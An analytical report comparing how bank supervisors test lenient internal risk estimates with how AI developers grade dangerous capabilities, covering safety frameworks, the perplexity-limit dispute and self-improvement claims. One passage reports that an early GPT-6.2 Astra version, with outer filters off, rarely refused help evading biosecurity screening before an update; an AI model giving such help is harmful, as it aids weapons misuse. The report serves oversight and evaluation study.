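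The shift to safer assets is harder to rule out. When Mariathasan and Merrouche controlled for different types of loan, their sample shrank to 148 observations and the average effect of approval was no longer significant, although the effect at weakly capitalised banks remained. Part of the fall was also intended, because the Basel Committee had set the formula so that requirements would be slightly lower for banks using models. In the German data, applying the formula to loans awaiting approval would have lowered their average risk weight from 61.6% to 59.0% with no change in PD. That 2.6-point drop is nearly as large as the 2.9-point drop across the 115 banks, though the first figure covers corporate loans and the second covers all assets.

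Risk estimates for trading books are easier to test than those for loans because trading books produce outcomes every day. A bank's loss should exceed its 99% one-day value-at-risk on about 2.5 days in a year of 250 trading days. If its daily results follow a normal distribution and it reports a figure 20% too low, its loss will exceed that figure on about 8 days. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng counted these days, called violations, in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* and found more of them at banks with less capital. This approach compares each bank's estimates with its own results, so it can detect understatement that all banks share. But turbulent markets can cause both violations and losses that reduce capital, so the test should check whether capital fell before the extra violations occurred.

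### Splitting disagreement into a modelled part and a residual

Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues (2026), in *Banking on Disagreement*, returned to US syndicated loans with newer data, from late 2014 to mid-2025. They tried to separate the disagreement that comes from banks' models from the rest. Since the models are secret, they approximated them in three steps:

1. For each bank, industry and quarter, take the PDs the bank reported over the previous three years, including those on loans it made alone.
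2. Fit a simple model that predicts these PDs from the borrower's profitability, size and debt, whether it is a private company, the volatility of its industry, and the loan's size and maturity.
3. Apply each bank's fitted model to the syndicated loans. The spread of the fitted PDs is the modelled disagreement, and whatever the fitted PDs don't explain is the residual.

The fitted models show that banks weigh the same facts differently. In transportation, for example, the weight on profitability varied by a factor of about four between banks. The weights were also stable over time, as we would expect if they reflected lasting differences in method.

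However, the split is only rough. On a typical loan, the highest and lowest reported PDs were 0.51 percentage points apart, while the fitted PDs were 1.47 points apart. The fitted gap is larger because the models rely heavily on data from smaller, riskier companies, so they overpredict PDs for large ones. On the syndicated loans, fitted PDs explained only about 12% of the variation in reported PDs.

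The split also fails to separate method from leniency. Suppose a bank has reported a PD of 1% for three years on borrowers whose true PD is 2%. The simple model is fitted to those reports, so it also predicts 1%. The residual is then zero, and the split attributes all of the leniency to modelling. Meanwhile, the residual includes private information about borrowers and any feature of the bank's real model that the simple one lacks.

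Jin and colleagues then tested whether capital affected reported PDs. They found no significant relationship between reported PDs and a bank's headroom, the gap between its capital ratio and its regulatory minimum. Banks with more headroom also followed their fitted models less closely. Jin and colleagues consider this inconsistent with leniency, since they would expect banks short of capital to depart from their models to report low PDs. But a bank that had been lenient for years would not need to depart from its fitted model, because the leniency would already be part of it.

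The study offers better evidence that banks believe their own PDs. Banks that were more pessimistic than the rest of the syndicate were more likely to leave it within a year, and loans on which banks disagreed more carried higher interest margins. Neither should happen if banks produce PDs only for the supervisor. Still, a bank can act on a sincere belief that is too optimistic.

### Why the results differ

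| Study | Period | Same borrower at the same time | Lasting bank differences removed | Source of the incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plosser and Santos | 2010–2013 | Yes | In some tests | Tier 1 ratio | Lower PDs with less capital |
| Behn and colleagues | 2008–2012 | Yes | Yes | Whether the PD affects capital | PDs 22–29% lower |
| Mariathasan and Merrouche | 2004–2010 | No | Yes | Approval of the model | Average risk weight 2.9 points lower |
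| Jin and colleagues | 2014–2025 | No | No | Headroom above the minimum | No significant difference |

The results conflict less than they seem to. Jin and colleagues estimate that PDs are about 1% higher for each extra point of headroom, but the uncertainty range runs from roughly 5% lower to 7% higher. Plosser and Santos's effect of 0.073 percentage points is about 3% of the average PD in their sample, well inside that range, so the 2026 study doesn't rule out an effect of this size even though it didn't find one.

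Its capital test also controls for less. It accounts for the borrower's accounts and includes a separate constant for each quarter, but has no borrower-by-time or bank effects. Banks with more headroom may lend to different companies or use methods that give lower PDs, and either difference could hide a real effect of capital. Jin and colleagues designed their study to explain loan terms, for which the missing controls mattered less.

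The incentive may have weakened. The earlier studies covered banks that were rebuilding their capital after the financial crisis, whereas banks in the 2026 sample had average headroom of 3.5 percentage points. US law also limits what a bank can gain from a low PD. Under the Collins Amendment to the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a large bank's capital requirement can't fall below the one set by the standardised approach, so lowering a PD doesn't reduce the requirement where that floor applies.

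Supervision changed too. US banks in the 2026 sample report their PDs every quarter as part of the Federal Reserve's stress tests, and errors can lead to limits on dividends. Mariathasan and Merrouche found that risk weights fell less after model approval in countries with stronger external audits, and fell more where supervisors had many banks with approved models to oversee. If closer scrutiny reduces leniency, a later study should find less of it.

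The type of loan is a less convincing explanation. Jin and colleagues looked at PDs when banks first made the loans, but Plosser and Santos found a particularly strong effect on new loans. The country studied doesn't settle the question either. Behn and colleagues list a study of German ratings by Berg and Koziol (2017) as confirming their findings, while Jin and colleagues cite it for how banks' models, lending relationships and industry expertise can produce disagreement, and both can be true of the same banks.

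### Weak banks may have weak models

A correlation between low capital and low PDs could arise without any response to incentives. Suppose a bank sincerely adopts an optimistic model. It lends to companies that other banks turn down, charges them too little, and loses money when they default. Its capital falls, and its PDs are still low. Plosser and Santos reply that incompetence should make PDs inaccurate but not consistently low. But optimistic errors lead a bank to make bad loans, so they are more likely than pessimistic errors to leave it short of capital.

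Bank effects remove this problem only if the bank has been equally optimistic throughout. A supervisor could also check the order of events. If the bank became lenient because capital was scarce, its capital ratio should have fallen before its PDs did. If a poor model produced the low PDs, they should have appeared before the losses.

The German comparison is less vulnerable because it is between a bank's approved portfolios and its own unapproved ones. Behn and colleagues also found that the approved models were better at separating borrowers who later defaulted from those who didn't. This is only partial evidence against careless modelling, because a model can rank borrowers well and still set all their PDs too low. Banks may also have submitted their most optimistic models first, which would be a self-serving choice even if nobody had altered any PDs.

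Mariathasan and Merrouche tried to rule out weak models by looking at loans in difficulty. If the models were missing bad borrowers, these loans should have increased at weakly capitalised banks after approval, but they did not. However, they acknowledge that such banks may be slower to admit that a loan is in difficulty. They also argued that closer supervision would not affect honest mistakes, because a supervisor is unlikely to know more about a bank's risks than the bank does. But the ECB's later inspections produced thousands of findings about data and method, which suggests that outsiders can uncover honest mistakes too.

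### Motives that a capital test misses

Estimates could still be lenient even if the test found no effect of capital. A bank with plenty of capital can still use a low PD to pay higher dividends or lend more. Loan officers may want a deal approved regardless of the bank's capital ratio, especially if their pay depends on the deal. If these motives are equally strong in good and bad years, the bank effect absorbs them.

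Comparing banks' ratings with those of external agencies can reveal some optimism. According to Jin and colleagues, Owens and Sokolowski (2025) made this comparison and found a jump in the distribution at the point where the two ratings agree, with banks tending to be more optimistic. Ordinary disagreement should produce a smooth distribution there. The jump suggests that banks look at the agency's rating and prefer theirs to be slightly higher, whatever their capital. But the comparison can't reveal optimism that banks and agencies share, and it can't be made for the many borrowers that have no agency rating.

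Long relationships present a similar problem. Jin and colleagues found that a bank's PD for a borrower was about 2% lower for each year it had known the company. They attribute this to private information the bank gains over time that the client's accounts don't show. The cause could equally be loyalty, or reluctance to upset a profitable customer. Neither explanation involves capital, so choosing between them requires following the borrowers to see whether old clients default less often than new ones with the same accounts.

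## How supervisors reach a verdict and act on it

Economists can look for a pattern across many banks, but a supervisor has to decide whether one bank's estimate for one portfolio is too low, and what to do if it is. EU supervisors make these decisions every year in the benchmarking exercise that Article 78 requires.

### One annual exercise

The EBA gave this timetable for the 2023 exercise on credit risk:

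| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2022 | Reference date for the data |
| 11 April 2023 | Banks submit their estimates |
| End of April to end of June | Supervisors and the EBA check the data and produce the benchmarks |
| July to September | Supervisors examine banks that are far from the benchmark on important portfolios |
| October to December | The EBA collects explanations for the main outliers |
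| January to March 2024 | The EBA publishes the results and supervisors follow up |

The 2025 exercise took longer. It used data from the end of 2024, and the EBA published the results in June 2026, almost 18 months later. By then a bank may have changed its model or its loans.

The data checks matter because a bank that misreads the instructions can appear to have an unusual model. In the exercise for trading portfolios, banks first report a price for each instrument, and the EBA compares the prices before the banks calculate any risk. If a price looks wrong, the supervisor can ask the bank to price the instrument again. The EBA's *Results from the 2025 Market Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) measures dispersion as the gap between the upper and lower quartiles divided by their sum. For currency instruments, the dispersion in prices fell from 19% in 2024 to 3% in 2025, mainly because the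 EBA had clarified how to record one type of contract.

### What counts as a warning sign

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/180* (2017) tells supervisors how to carry out these assessments. For credit risk, they must treat the following as warning signs:

- The EBA has identified the bank's value as extreme.
- Banks' values for the same or similar portfolios differ significantly, or show unusually high or low diversity.
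- The bank's capital requirement is lower than the standardised approach would give.
- The bank's estimates differ from the defaults and losses that actually occurred.
- The bank's capital requirement is lower than those actual defaults and losses would give.

Supervisors must compare estimates with both the latest year's outcomes and the five-year average. Suppose a bank reports a probability of default (PD) of 0.6%, and 0.5% of its borrowers defaulted last year, but an average of 0.9% a year defaulted over five years. Only the five-year comparison suggests that the bank's estimate is too low.

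The threshold for an extreme value depends on how much banks disagree. For trading portfolios, the EBA treats a value as extreme if it is at least two standard deviations from the median. It calculates the standard deviation without the top and bottom 5% of values. On the broadest portfolio in 2025, the standard deviation of value-at-risk (VaR) was about 18.5% of the median, so a bank's figure had to be 37% below the median to count as extreme. The lowest of the 16 banks was 32% below, which did not meet the threshold but would have if banks had agreed more closely.

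An extreme value is a reason to examine the model but does not prove it wrong, as the European Commission points out in the regulation.

### The inquiry

The supervisor starts with the bank's own validation reports, the model's documentation and records of earlier inspections. If these aren't enough, the supervisor can send questions, interview staff or visit the bank. The regulation lists 14 things to consider for credit risk, and most of them bear on one of three questions:

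| Question | Examples from the regulation |
|---|---|
| Are the bank's loans different? | Recent changes in the portfolio, economic conditions, how the bank recovers money after a default |
| Is its method different? | Length of the data history, inclusion of bad years, definition of default, number of rating grades, treatment of unfinished recoveries |
| Were its estimates accurate? | Predicted and actual default rates, losses and exposures at default |

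For low-default portfolios, the supervisor must also check whether the bank ranks borrowers differently from its peers or ranks them the same way but assigns different PDs to its grades. Other checks cover how often the bank updates its ratings and how independent they are of agency ratings.

The credit-risk criteria do not cover the bank's need for capital, which was the main variable in the studies of incentives, or whether the bank's choices all lower the estimate. A supervisor will normally know the bank's capital position and can take it into account, but someone who only works through the criteria will learn more about the bank's method than about whether its estimate is lenient.

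For trading models, the European Commission also requires supervisors to examine a bank whose simulated daily profits and losses are very different from its peers', even if its capital requirement is similar. Two errors can cancel out on a test portfolio but not on the bank's real one. After accounting for the options that the rules allow, supervisors look for causes of the remaining differences, such as misunderstandings, missing risk factors or different data.

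Supervisors have three months after the EBA circulates its results to share their conclusions with the EBA and other supervisors of the same banking group. They must give their reasons and their view of how far the bank may have underestimated its capital requirement.

### The 2025 verdicts

For credit risk, supervisors completed questionnaires on 87 institutions. According to the EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026), they judged on average almost 50% of the assessed estimates adequate. In several portfolios, they found about 10% to 13% of estimates unjustifiably low. The share they found unjustifiably high rarely exceeded 5%. The remaining third or so presumably includes deviations that supervisors considered justified.

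In 49% of responses, supervisors had not used the benchmarks to identify new underestimates. The EBA explains that in many cases supervisors already knew about the underestimates and were dealing with them through existing measures or the roadmap for repairing models. This is plausible, because some banks were still using partly non-compliant models when they submitted their data. But it also makes the exercise a weak test of whether benchmarks can find problems that inspections miss. If the EBA's explanation is right, supervisors will probably use the benchmarks more once the repairs are complete.

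For trading models, the EBA received questionnaires on 39 banks:

| Supervisor's verdict | Banks |
|---|---|
| Consistent with the benchmarks | 25 |
| Too low, but justified | 8 |
| Too high, but justified | 4 |
| Too low and not justified | 1 |
| Too high and not justified | 1 |

These figures count banks, while the credit-risk percentages count estimates, so the two are not directly comparable. Supervisors gave both unjustified cases low priority. They planned or reported action at three banks, and only one of them had a deadline for improving its model. Supervisors could also explain almost all deviations the previous year, according to an excerpt published by Hungary's central bank (MNB, 2025).

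The reasons behind these verdicts are less reassuring than the totals. The most common explanation for a possible underestimate, given in 10 of 36 cases, was a difference in methodology. Other common explanations were test portfolios that did not resemble the bank's real positions, substitutes for missing data, and differences in model calibration. A difference in methodology explains how a bank arrived at a low figure, but the supervisor also needs a reason to think that the method suits the bank's positions before accepting the figure as justified.

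### How much a verdict can establish

A verdict is a supervisor's judgment about whether an estimate complies with the rules and whether the bank has explained its deviation well enough. The supervisor has no independent measure of true risk to check the estimate against. Actual defaults help where there are enough of them, but for a low-default portfolio the supervisor may have little beyond the bank's documents and its peers' estimates, which may contain the same error.

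In the 2025 results, supervisors found at least twice as many unjustified low estimates as high ones in several portfolios. Banks' errors may tend to favour the banks, but supervisors also look harder for low estimates. Article 78 only requires them to correct underestimates, and two of the five warning signs are specific to underestimation, while none is specific to overestimation. High estimates are also easier to justify, because a bank can point to a margin of conservatism or an increase the supervisor imposed.

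Unequal scrutiny alone could produce the observed gap. Suppose banks have no general tendency towards leniency, and 12% of their estimates are unjustifiably low while another 12% are unjustifiably high. If supervisors detect 90% of the low ones and 40% of the high ones, they will report 10.8% of all estimates as too low and 4.8% as too high, which is close to the actual results.

One could test the verdicts by tracking defaults on the loans. If supervisors can tell justified deviations from unjustified ones, the low estimates they rejected should have understated later defaults by more than the low estimates they accepted. Two supervisors could also assess the same file without knowing each other's conclusions, since some supervisors may be consistently stricter than others.

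### Repairs, add-ons and withdrawal

If the problem is the model, the supervisor can require the bank to repair it. The bank then redevelops or recalibrates the model, validates it and applies for approval of any material changes. This deals with the cause, but it can take years.

In the meantime, the supervisor can impose an add-on, which raises an estimate or the capital requirement directly. At the end of 2022, the median supervisory add-on to PDs for large companies was 3.3% of the PD and the mean was 11.9% (EBA data), so a few banks must have had much larger add-ons than the rest. An add-on works quickly but leaves the model unchanged. If the model ranks borrowers badly, raising every PD by the same proportion won't improve the ranking.

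Add-ons can also increase dispersion, as supervisors' multipliers did in the Basel Committee's first trading exercise. In the 2025 exercise, the dispersion in approximate capital requirements for interest-rate portfolios was 19% with supervisors' actual multipliers and 15% with the same minimum multiplier for every bank.

The most severe remedy is to withdraw approval to use the model. Under Article 101 of the Capital Requirements Directive, a bank that no longer meets the conditions for using a model must show that the effect is immaterial or present a plan to restore compliance. If the bank is unlikely to comply in time, the supervisor must revoke its permission or limit it to the areas that do comply. The bank then generally has to use a simpler or standardised approach for the affected exposures. This removes the bank's discretion over the estimates but also discards any useful information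 in the model.

### The output floor

All of these remedies require the supervisor to find something wrong with a particular bank. The output floor does not. It limits how far internal models can reduce a bank's total risk-weighted assets (RWA):

RWA after the floor = the larger of (RWA using models) and (72.5% × RWA under standardised approaches)

When the European Commission adopted its regulation in 2016, it wanted supervisors to use standardised results for credit risk only as benchmarks, not as floors. The Basel Committee adopted the output floor a year later, in the final Basel III reforms.

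Suppose three banks would each have RWA of €100 billion under the standardised approaches:

| | RWA from accurate estimates | RWA the bank reports | RWA after the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | €60 billion | €60 billion | €72.5 billion |
| Bank B | €75 billion | €60 billion | €72.5 billion |
| Bank C | €100 billion | €80 billion | €80 billion |

Bank A has safe loans and has measured them correctly, but the floor raises its RWA by 21%. Bank B has understated its RWA by €15 billion, and the floor adds back €12.5 billion of that. Bank C has understated its RWA by more than Bank B, but the floor has no effect because Bank C's reported figure is above it. The floor limits how much a bank can gain from low estimates, whatever their cause, so supervisors can't use it to tell which banks have been lenient.

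The argument for the output floor is that supervisors find it hard to tell whether a bank's low risk estimates come from its method or from optimism. The floor works in low-default portfolios, where there are too few defaults to show which it is. It can also limit an error that every bank shares, provided the standardised risk weights are not too low themselves. Once the floor applies, a bank gains nothing by lowering its estimates further, as is also true under the Collins Amendment in the US.

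Supporters also argue that the floor makes capital ratios more credible. Bastos e Santos and colleagues cite a 2012 survey of 130 investors, most of whom distrusted banks' RWA and wanted regulators to stop relying on internal models. The researchers themselves found that the Basel III reforms, particularly the floor, help reduce excessive variability in RWA, but they could examine this effect only with country-level data because the estimates for individual banks were confidential.

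The floor's drawback is that it makes capital requirements less sensitive to risk. Suppose a bank at the floor can make one of two €100 million loans, both with a standardised risk weight of 100%. Its model accurately gives the safer loan a risk weight of 40% and the riskier one 70%. As long as the floor still determines the bank's requirement, either loan adds €72.5 million to its RWA. The riskier loan probably pays more interest, so the floor can encourage the bank to take more risk.

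Standardised approaches don't eliminate disagreement either. In the 2025 exercise, the main component of the standardised approach for trading risk still had an average dispersion of 8%, compared with 14% for VaR, and supervisors selected seven banks for further review (EBA, 2026). Banks had trouble converting currencies and assigning shares to the right industry.

*On the comparison of capital requirements for global systemically important banks* (Baudino, Beissinger and colleagues, 2026) estimates the floor's effect on the largest banks in the euro area, Canada, Switzerland and Japan. The banks' median RWA was 28% of total assets. It would be 32% with the full 72.5% floor and 44% with only standardised approaches, so the floor would close about a quarter of the gap between the actual and fully standardised medians. Baudino and colleagues caution that differences in risk and in method "cannot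 be fully disentangled" with the available data, so the gap is not a measure of leniency.

They also found that countries where banks report lower RWA relative to assets often set higher required capital ratios. Supervisors may be compensating for models they think understate risk. If so, adding the floor without lowering those ratios could make banks hold extra capital twice for the same weakness.

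Countries are introducing the floor at different speeds:

| Jurisdiction | Timetable for the floor |
|---|---|
| China | 72.5% since January 2024 |
| Japan | 50% from March 2024, rising to 72.5% by March 2029 |
| Euro-area banking union | 50% from January 2025, rising to 72.5% by 2030, with some relief until the end of 2032 |
| Switzerland | 60% from March 2025, rising to 72.5% by 2028 |
| Canada | Paused at 67.5% since February 2025 |
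| United Kingdom | 60% from January 2027, rising to 72.5% in 2030 |

In March 2026, US authorities instead proposed to have no output floor and to bar banks from using internal models to set capital requirements for credit and operational risk. The largest banks could still use them for trading risk. A low PD would no longer reduce a bank's capital requirements for credit risk, but those requirements would also lose any information that the PD added.

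European banks are also moving away from models for trading risk. The EBA did not collect data on these models in 2026, because it expects most banks that use them to switch to the standardised approach under new rules. The banks that keep their models will have fewer peers to be compared with.

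## What AI developers' risk judgments contain and where they differ

Bank supervisors can compare banks because every bank reports the same few numbers in the same form. AI developers mostly publish grades and written arguments, and each company decides what to grade. Anyone comparing two developers first has to work out what each judgment means.

### How a developer reaches a judgment

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a set of company rules for dealing with dangerous capabilities. The framework sets capability thresholds, which describe what a model must be able to do for the company to treat it as a serious danger. Each company tests its models and argues either that a model is below a threshold or that its safeguards are strong enough. The company usually publishes the main evidence in a system card, a document released with the model.

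Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must cover the threats considered, the test results, the safeguards and the risk that remains after them, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. Anthropic's own experts write the report, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate. The policy requires an overall assessment of risk, which can be given in words, with or without a probability.

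OpenAI grades a model "High" if it could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and "Critical" if it could create unprecedented ones, according to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too.

Google DeepMind uses "critical" differently. Its Critical Capability Levels are the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without added safeguards. According to an earlier version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company sets these levels by identifying the main ways a model could lead to severe harm and then the minimum capabilities each would require. Before a broad release, an internal body must approve a safety case, a documented argument that the model is safe enough (ConductAtlas, in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*).

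A grade combines an estimate with a standard of proof. Suppose two developers each think there is a 20% chance that their model has crossed a threshold. One treats the threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out, and the other does so only if crossing is more likely than not. They will publish opposite grades despite having the same estimate. OpenAI applied the more cautious standard in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), when it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model Astra. An outsider who saw only the grades might mistake a difference in the standard of proof for leniency.

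### Three approaches to biological misuse

All three companies assess whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The table also shows what lies behind each difference.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use a catastrophic weapon; a higher threshold for novel weapons | High: amplifies existing routes to severe harm. Critical: opens new ones | Minimum capability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards | Definitions |
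| Evidence | Internal and outside tests of capabilities and behaviour | Separate tests for High and Critical, plus exploratory tests | Early-warning tests, then a broader analysis | Definitions and models |
| Conclusion | Written assessment of the remaining risk | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are both High | Decision on whether the risk is acceptable | Definitions, models and readings of evidence |
| Stated uncertainty | No guarantees, because attackers adapt | Some newer tests are only exploratory | Some monitoring tools are still in development | Readings of evidence and safeguards |

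The definitions use different baselines even where they sound alike. A model meets Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if a well-funded team could use it to do what would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In the April 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI measured High biological capability against the tools available in 2021.

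The choice of baseline can change how much a new model appears to help. Suppose a team has a 5% chance of completing a task with the tools of 2021, 10% with those of 2023 and 20% with a new model. The new model makes success four times as likely compared with the 2021 tools, but only twice as likely compared with the 2023 tools. Developers need trials to measure such effects, and the design of those trials introduces further differences.

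Developers also differ in which risks they cover. OpenAI rates both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Anthropic's policy has four capability thresholds, but none is specific to cyberattacks, so Anthropic has no grade to compare with OpenAI's. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* covers both cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

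Differences between models are easiest to see when one company assesses them. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol below High. It assessed both under the same framework and published the results together. If it was equally strict with both, the difference in ratings must come from the models rather than from its method or any leniency. A shared-borrower exercise does the reverse, by having different analysts assess the same case.

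The same evidence can also support more than one reading. In Bio-Probe, one of OpenAI's exploratory tests, a model predicts which hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). If a model predicted 14 of 21 yes-or-no outcomes correctly, the 95% confidence range for its true success rate would be about 43% to 85%. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether that model was guessing or was a capable research assistant.

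Even a complete measure of capability would not determine the risk, because safeguards also matter. Two developers with equally capable models could therefore face different risks. SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, tested several configurations of the same underlying model for its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). With the outer filters switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening meant to stop misuse. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all.

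A developer's risk judgment can also depend on its competitors. OpenAI has said it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic may use a "marginal risk analysis" to argue that its own models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models already create. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% without AI, 3% with rivals' models and 3.2% once Anthropic's are available too. Anthropic could report that AI has more than tripled the risk or that its own models have added 0.2 percentage points. Both are correct, but comparing the second figure with another company's total would be misleading. If marginal analysis plays a major role in a decision to proceed, Anthropic's board and an oversight trust must also approve the report.

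### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that developers could share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that perplexity could inform common safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. The calculation starts with the probability p that the model gave to each token (a word or fragment of a word) that actually came next:

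loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's average loss per token was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and its models began to solve open mathematical problems at around 0.76, according to *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), an article in The Rupture Brief. With natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.69 to 2.14, which means the models' uncertainty about each token fell from the equivalent of about 2.7 equally likely options to about 2.1.

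Pachocki proposes that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that they not cross a limit until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He called loss an excellent research tool and published Anthropic's figures, but he objected to basing a limit on it. Loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs and teaches it skills such as writing code.

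The gap shows up in OpenAI's own models. The commentator 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, collected the figures from Kaplan's reply:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Kaplan also warned that a cap on pretraining alone would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

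Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress would continue under such a cap. Among reasoning models with public weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose at 52% of the overall rate, with a confidence range of 35% to 75%. A cap might therefore slow progress by about half at most. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to the leading private models, especially if a cap gave companies a stronger reason to improve the later stages.

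Each company also measures loss on its own private code, so a model from one can't be ranked against a model from another. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their average losses per token are 0.80 and 1.00. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still be using different code. They would need a shared test, much like the portfolios that supervisors give to banks, and would have to keep its text out of training data, since a model that had already seen the text would predict it too well.

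Differences in method therefore explain why the companies' figures are not comparable. The argument about limits is mostly about what a limit should measure, so Pachocki and Kaplan could both be right about the evidence. Pachocki regards prediction as the source of a model's intelligence, whereas Kaplan wants a limit to reflect what the finished model can do. Kaplan's objection is strongest against a limit based only on loss, but Pachocki's proposal allowed for other measurements. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), likewise accepted that perplexity misses at least half the picture but still considered it worth tracking.

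Self-interest is harder to assess. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures told competitors where OpenAI stood, so disclosure had a drawback for the company. But a limit on loss would most constrain the company furthest ahead in pretraining, and outsiders can't be sure which company that is because the scales aren't comparable. Without knowing who would gain from the limit, they can't test whether either position follows from self-interest.

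### Two accounts of progress at Google DeepMind

The other dispute arose within a single company, Google DeepMind. In October 2026, it reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

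The following month, the company's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026).

Both accounts can be true. Suppose a company's index rises by 10 points in one year through human work alone. The next year, human work contributes only 6 points because the remaining problems are harder, and AI assistance contributes another 4. AI is now a major factor in the gains, but the index is rising no faster than before.

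Anthropic defines a "dramatic acceleration" as progress at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest rate seen over an extended period without significant help from AI, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. In its example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, for a combined gain of 9 times. Doubling that rate would mean two years of progress in one, or a gain of 81 times. A developer could credit AI with a large share of its progress and still be far below this threshold.

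Conclusions about the pace of AI progress also depend on the measure used. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI fitted trends to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes the share of research and development that AI carries out. That share could rise sharply while the pace of progress stayed the same.

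Differences in meaning can't explain everything, however. If Kavukcuoglu's recent gains include Gemini 4 Argon, the two accounts give different causes for the same improvement. Method may explain the disagreement, because computing power, investment and AI assistance all increased together, and nobody can rerun the year without one of them to measure its effect. The company may also have learned something new between October and the end of November.

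Self-interest might also have contributed. A company that reports a speed-up to a safety-minded audience may face calls for stricter safeguards, while a chief executive giving an interview has reason to describe rapid progress. As in the test of leniency at banks, the organisation stayed the same while the incentive changed, but the speaker, the question and the date also changed, so the contrast is not good evidence of a motive.

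Access to internal data might help, though perhaps less than hoped. METR, which evaluates AI models, examined the same question at another company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain.

### What regulators can see

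Developers wrote the first frameworks voluntarily. GovAI, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act.

| Rules | Start | What developers disclose | Independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework; critical safety incidents within 15 days | No compulsory audit |
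| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published framework; critical safety incidents within 72 hours | A state office will assess developers |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar to California and New York | Annual independent audit from 2028 |
| EU Code of Practice | August 2025 | Framework and model reports sent to the EU's AI Office | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

The dates and deadlines for the state laws come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a first violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. The law's new office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks.

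In addition to the framework, California requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment when it releases a new model, and to send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The EU's AI Office receives fuller reports, which include the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable, but the public may see only a summary.

These rules let regulators check whether a developer has followed its own procedures. None of them requires several developers to assess the same model with the same test, as Article 78 requires banks to estimate risk for the same portfolios. An auditor who compares a developer's conduct with its framework can find broken commitments but can't tell whether the framework's thresholds were set too high.

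A developer's framework and the law can also define the same term differently. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. In its policy, Anthropic uses the term for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence, and it covers the legal definition in separate documents. A model's catastrophic risk could therefore be low under one definition and high under the other.

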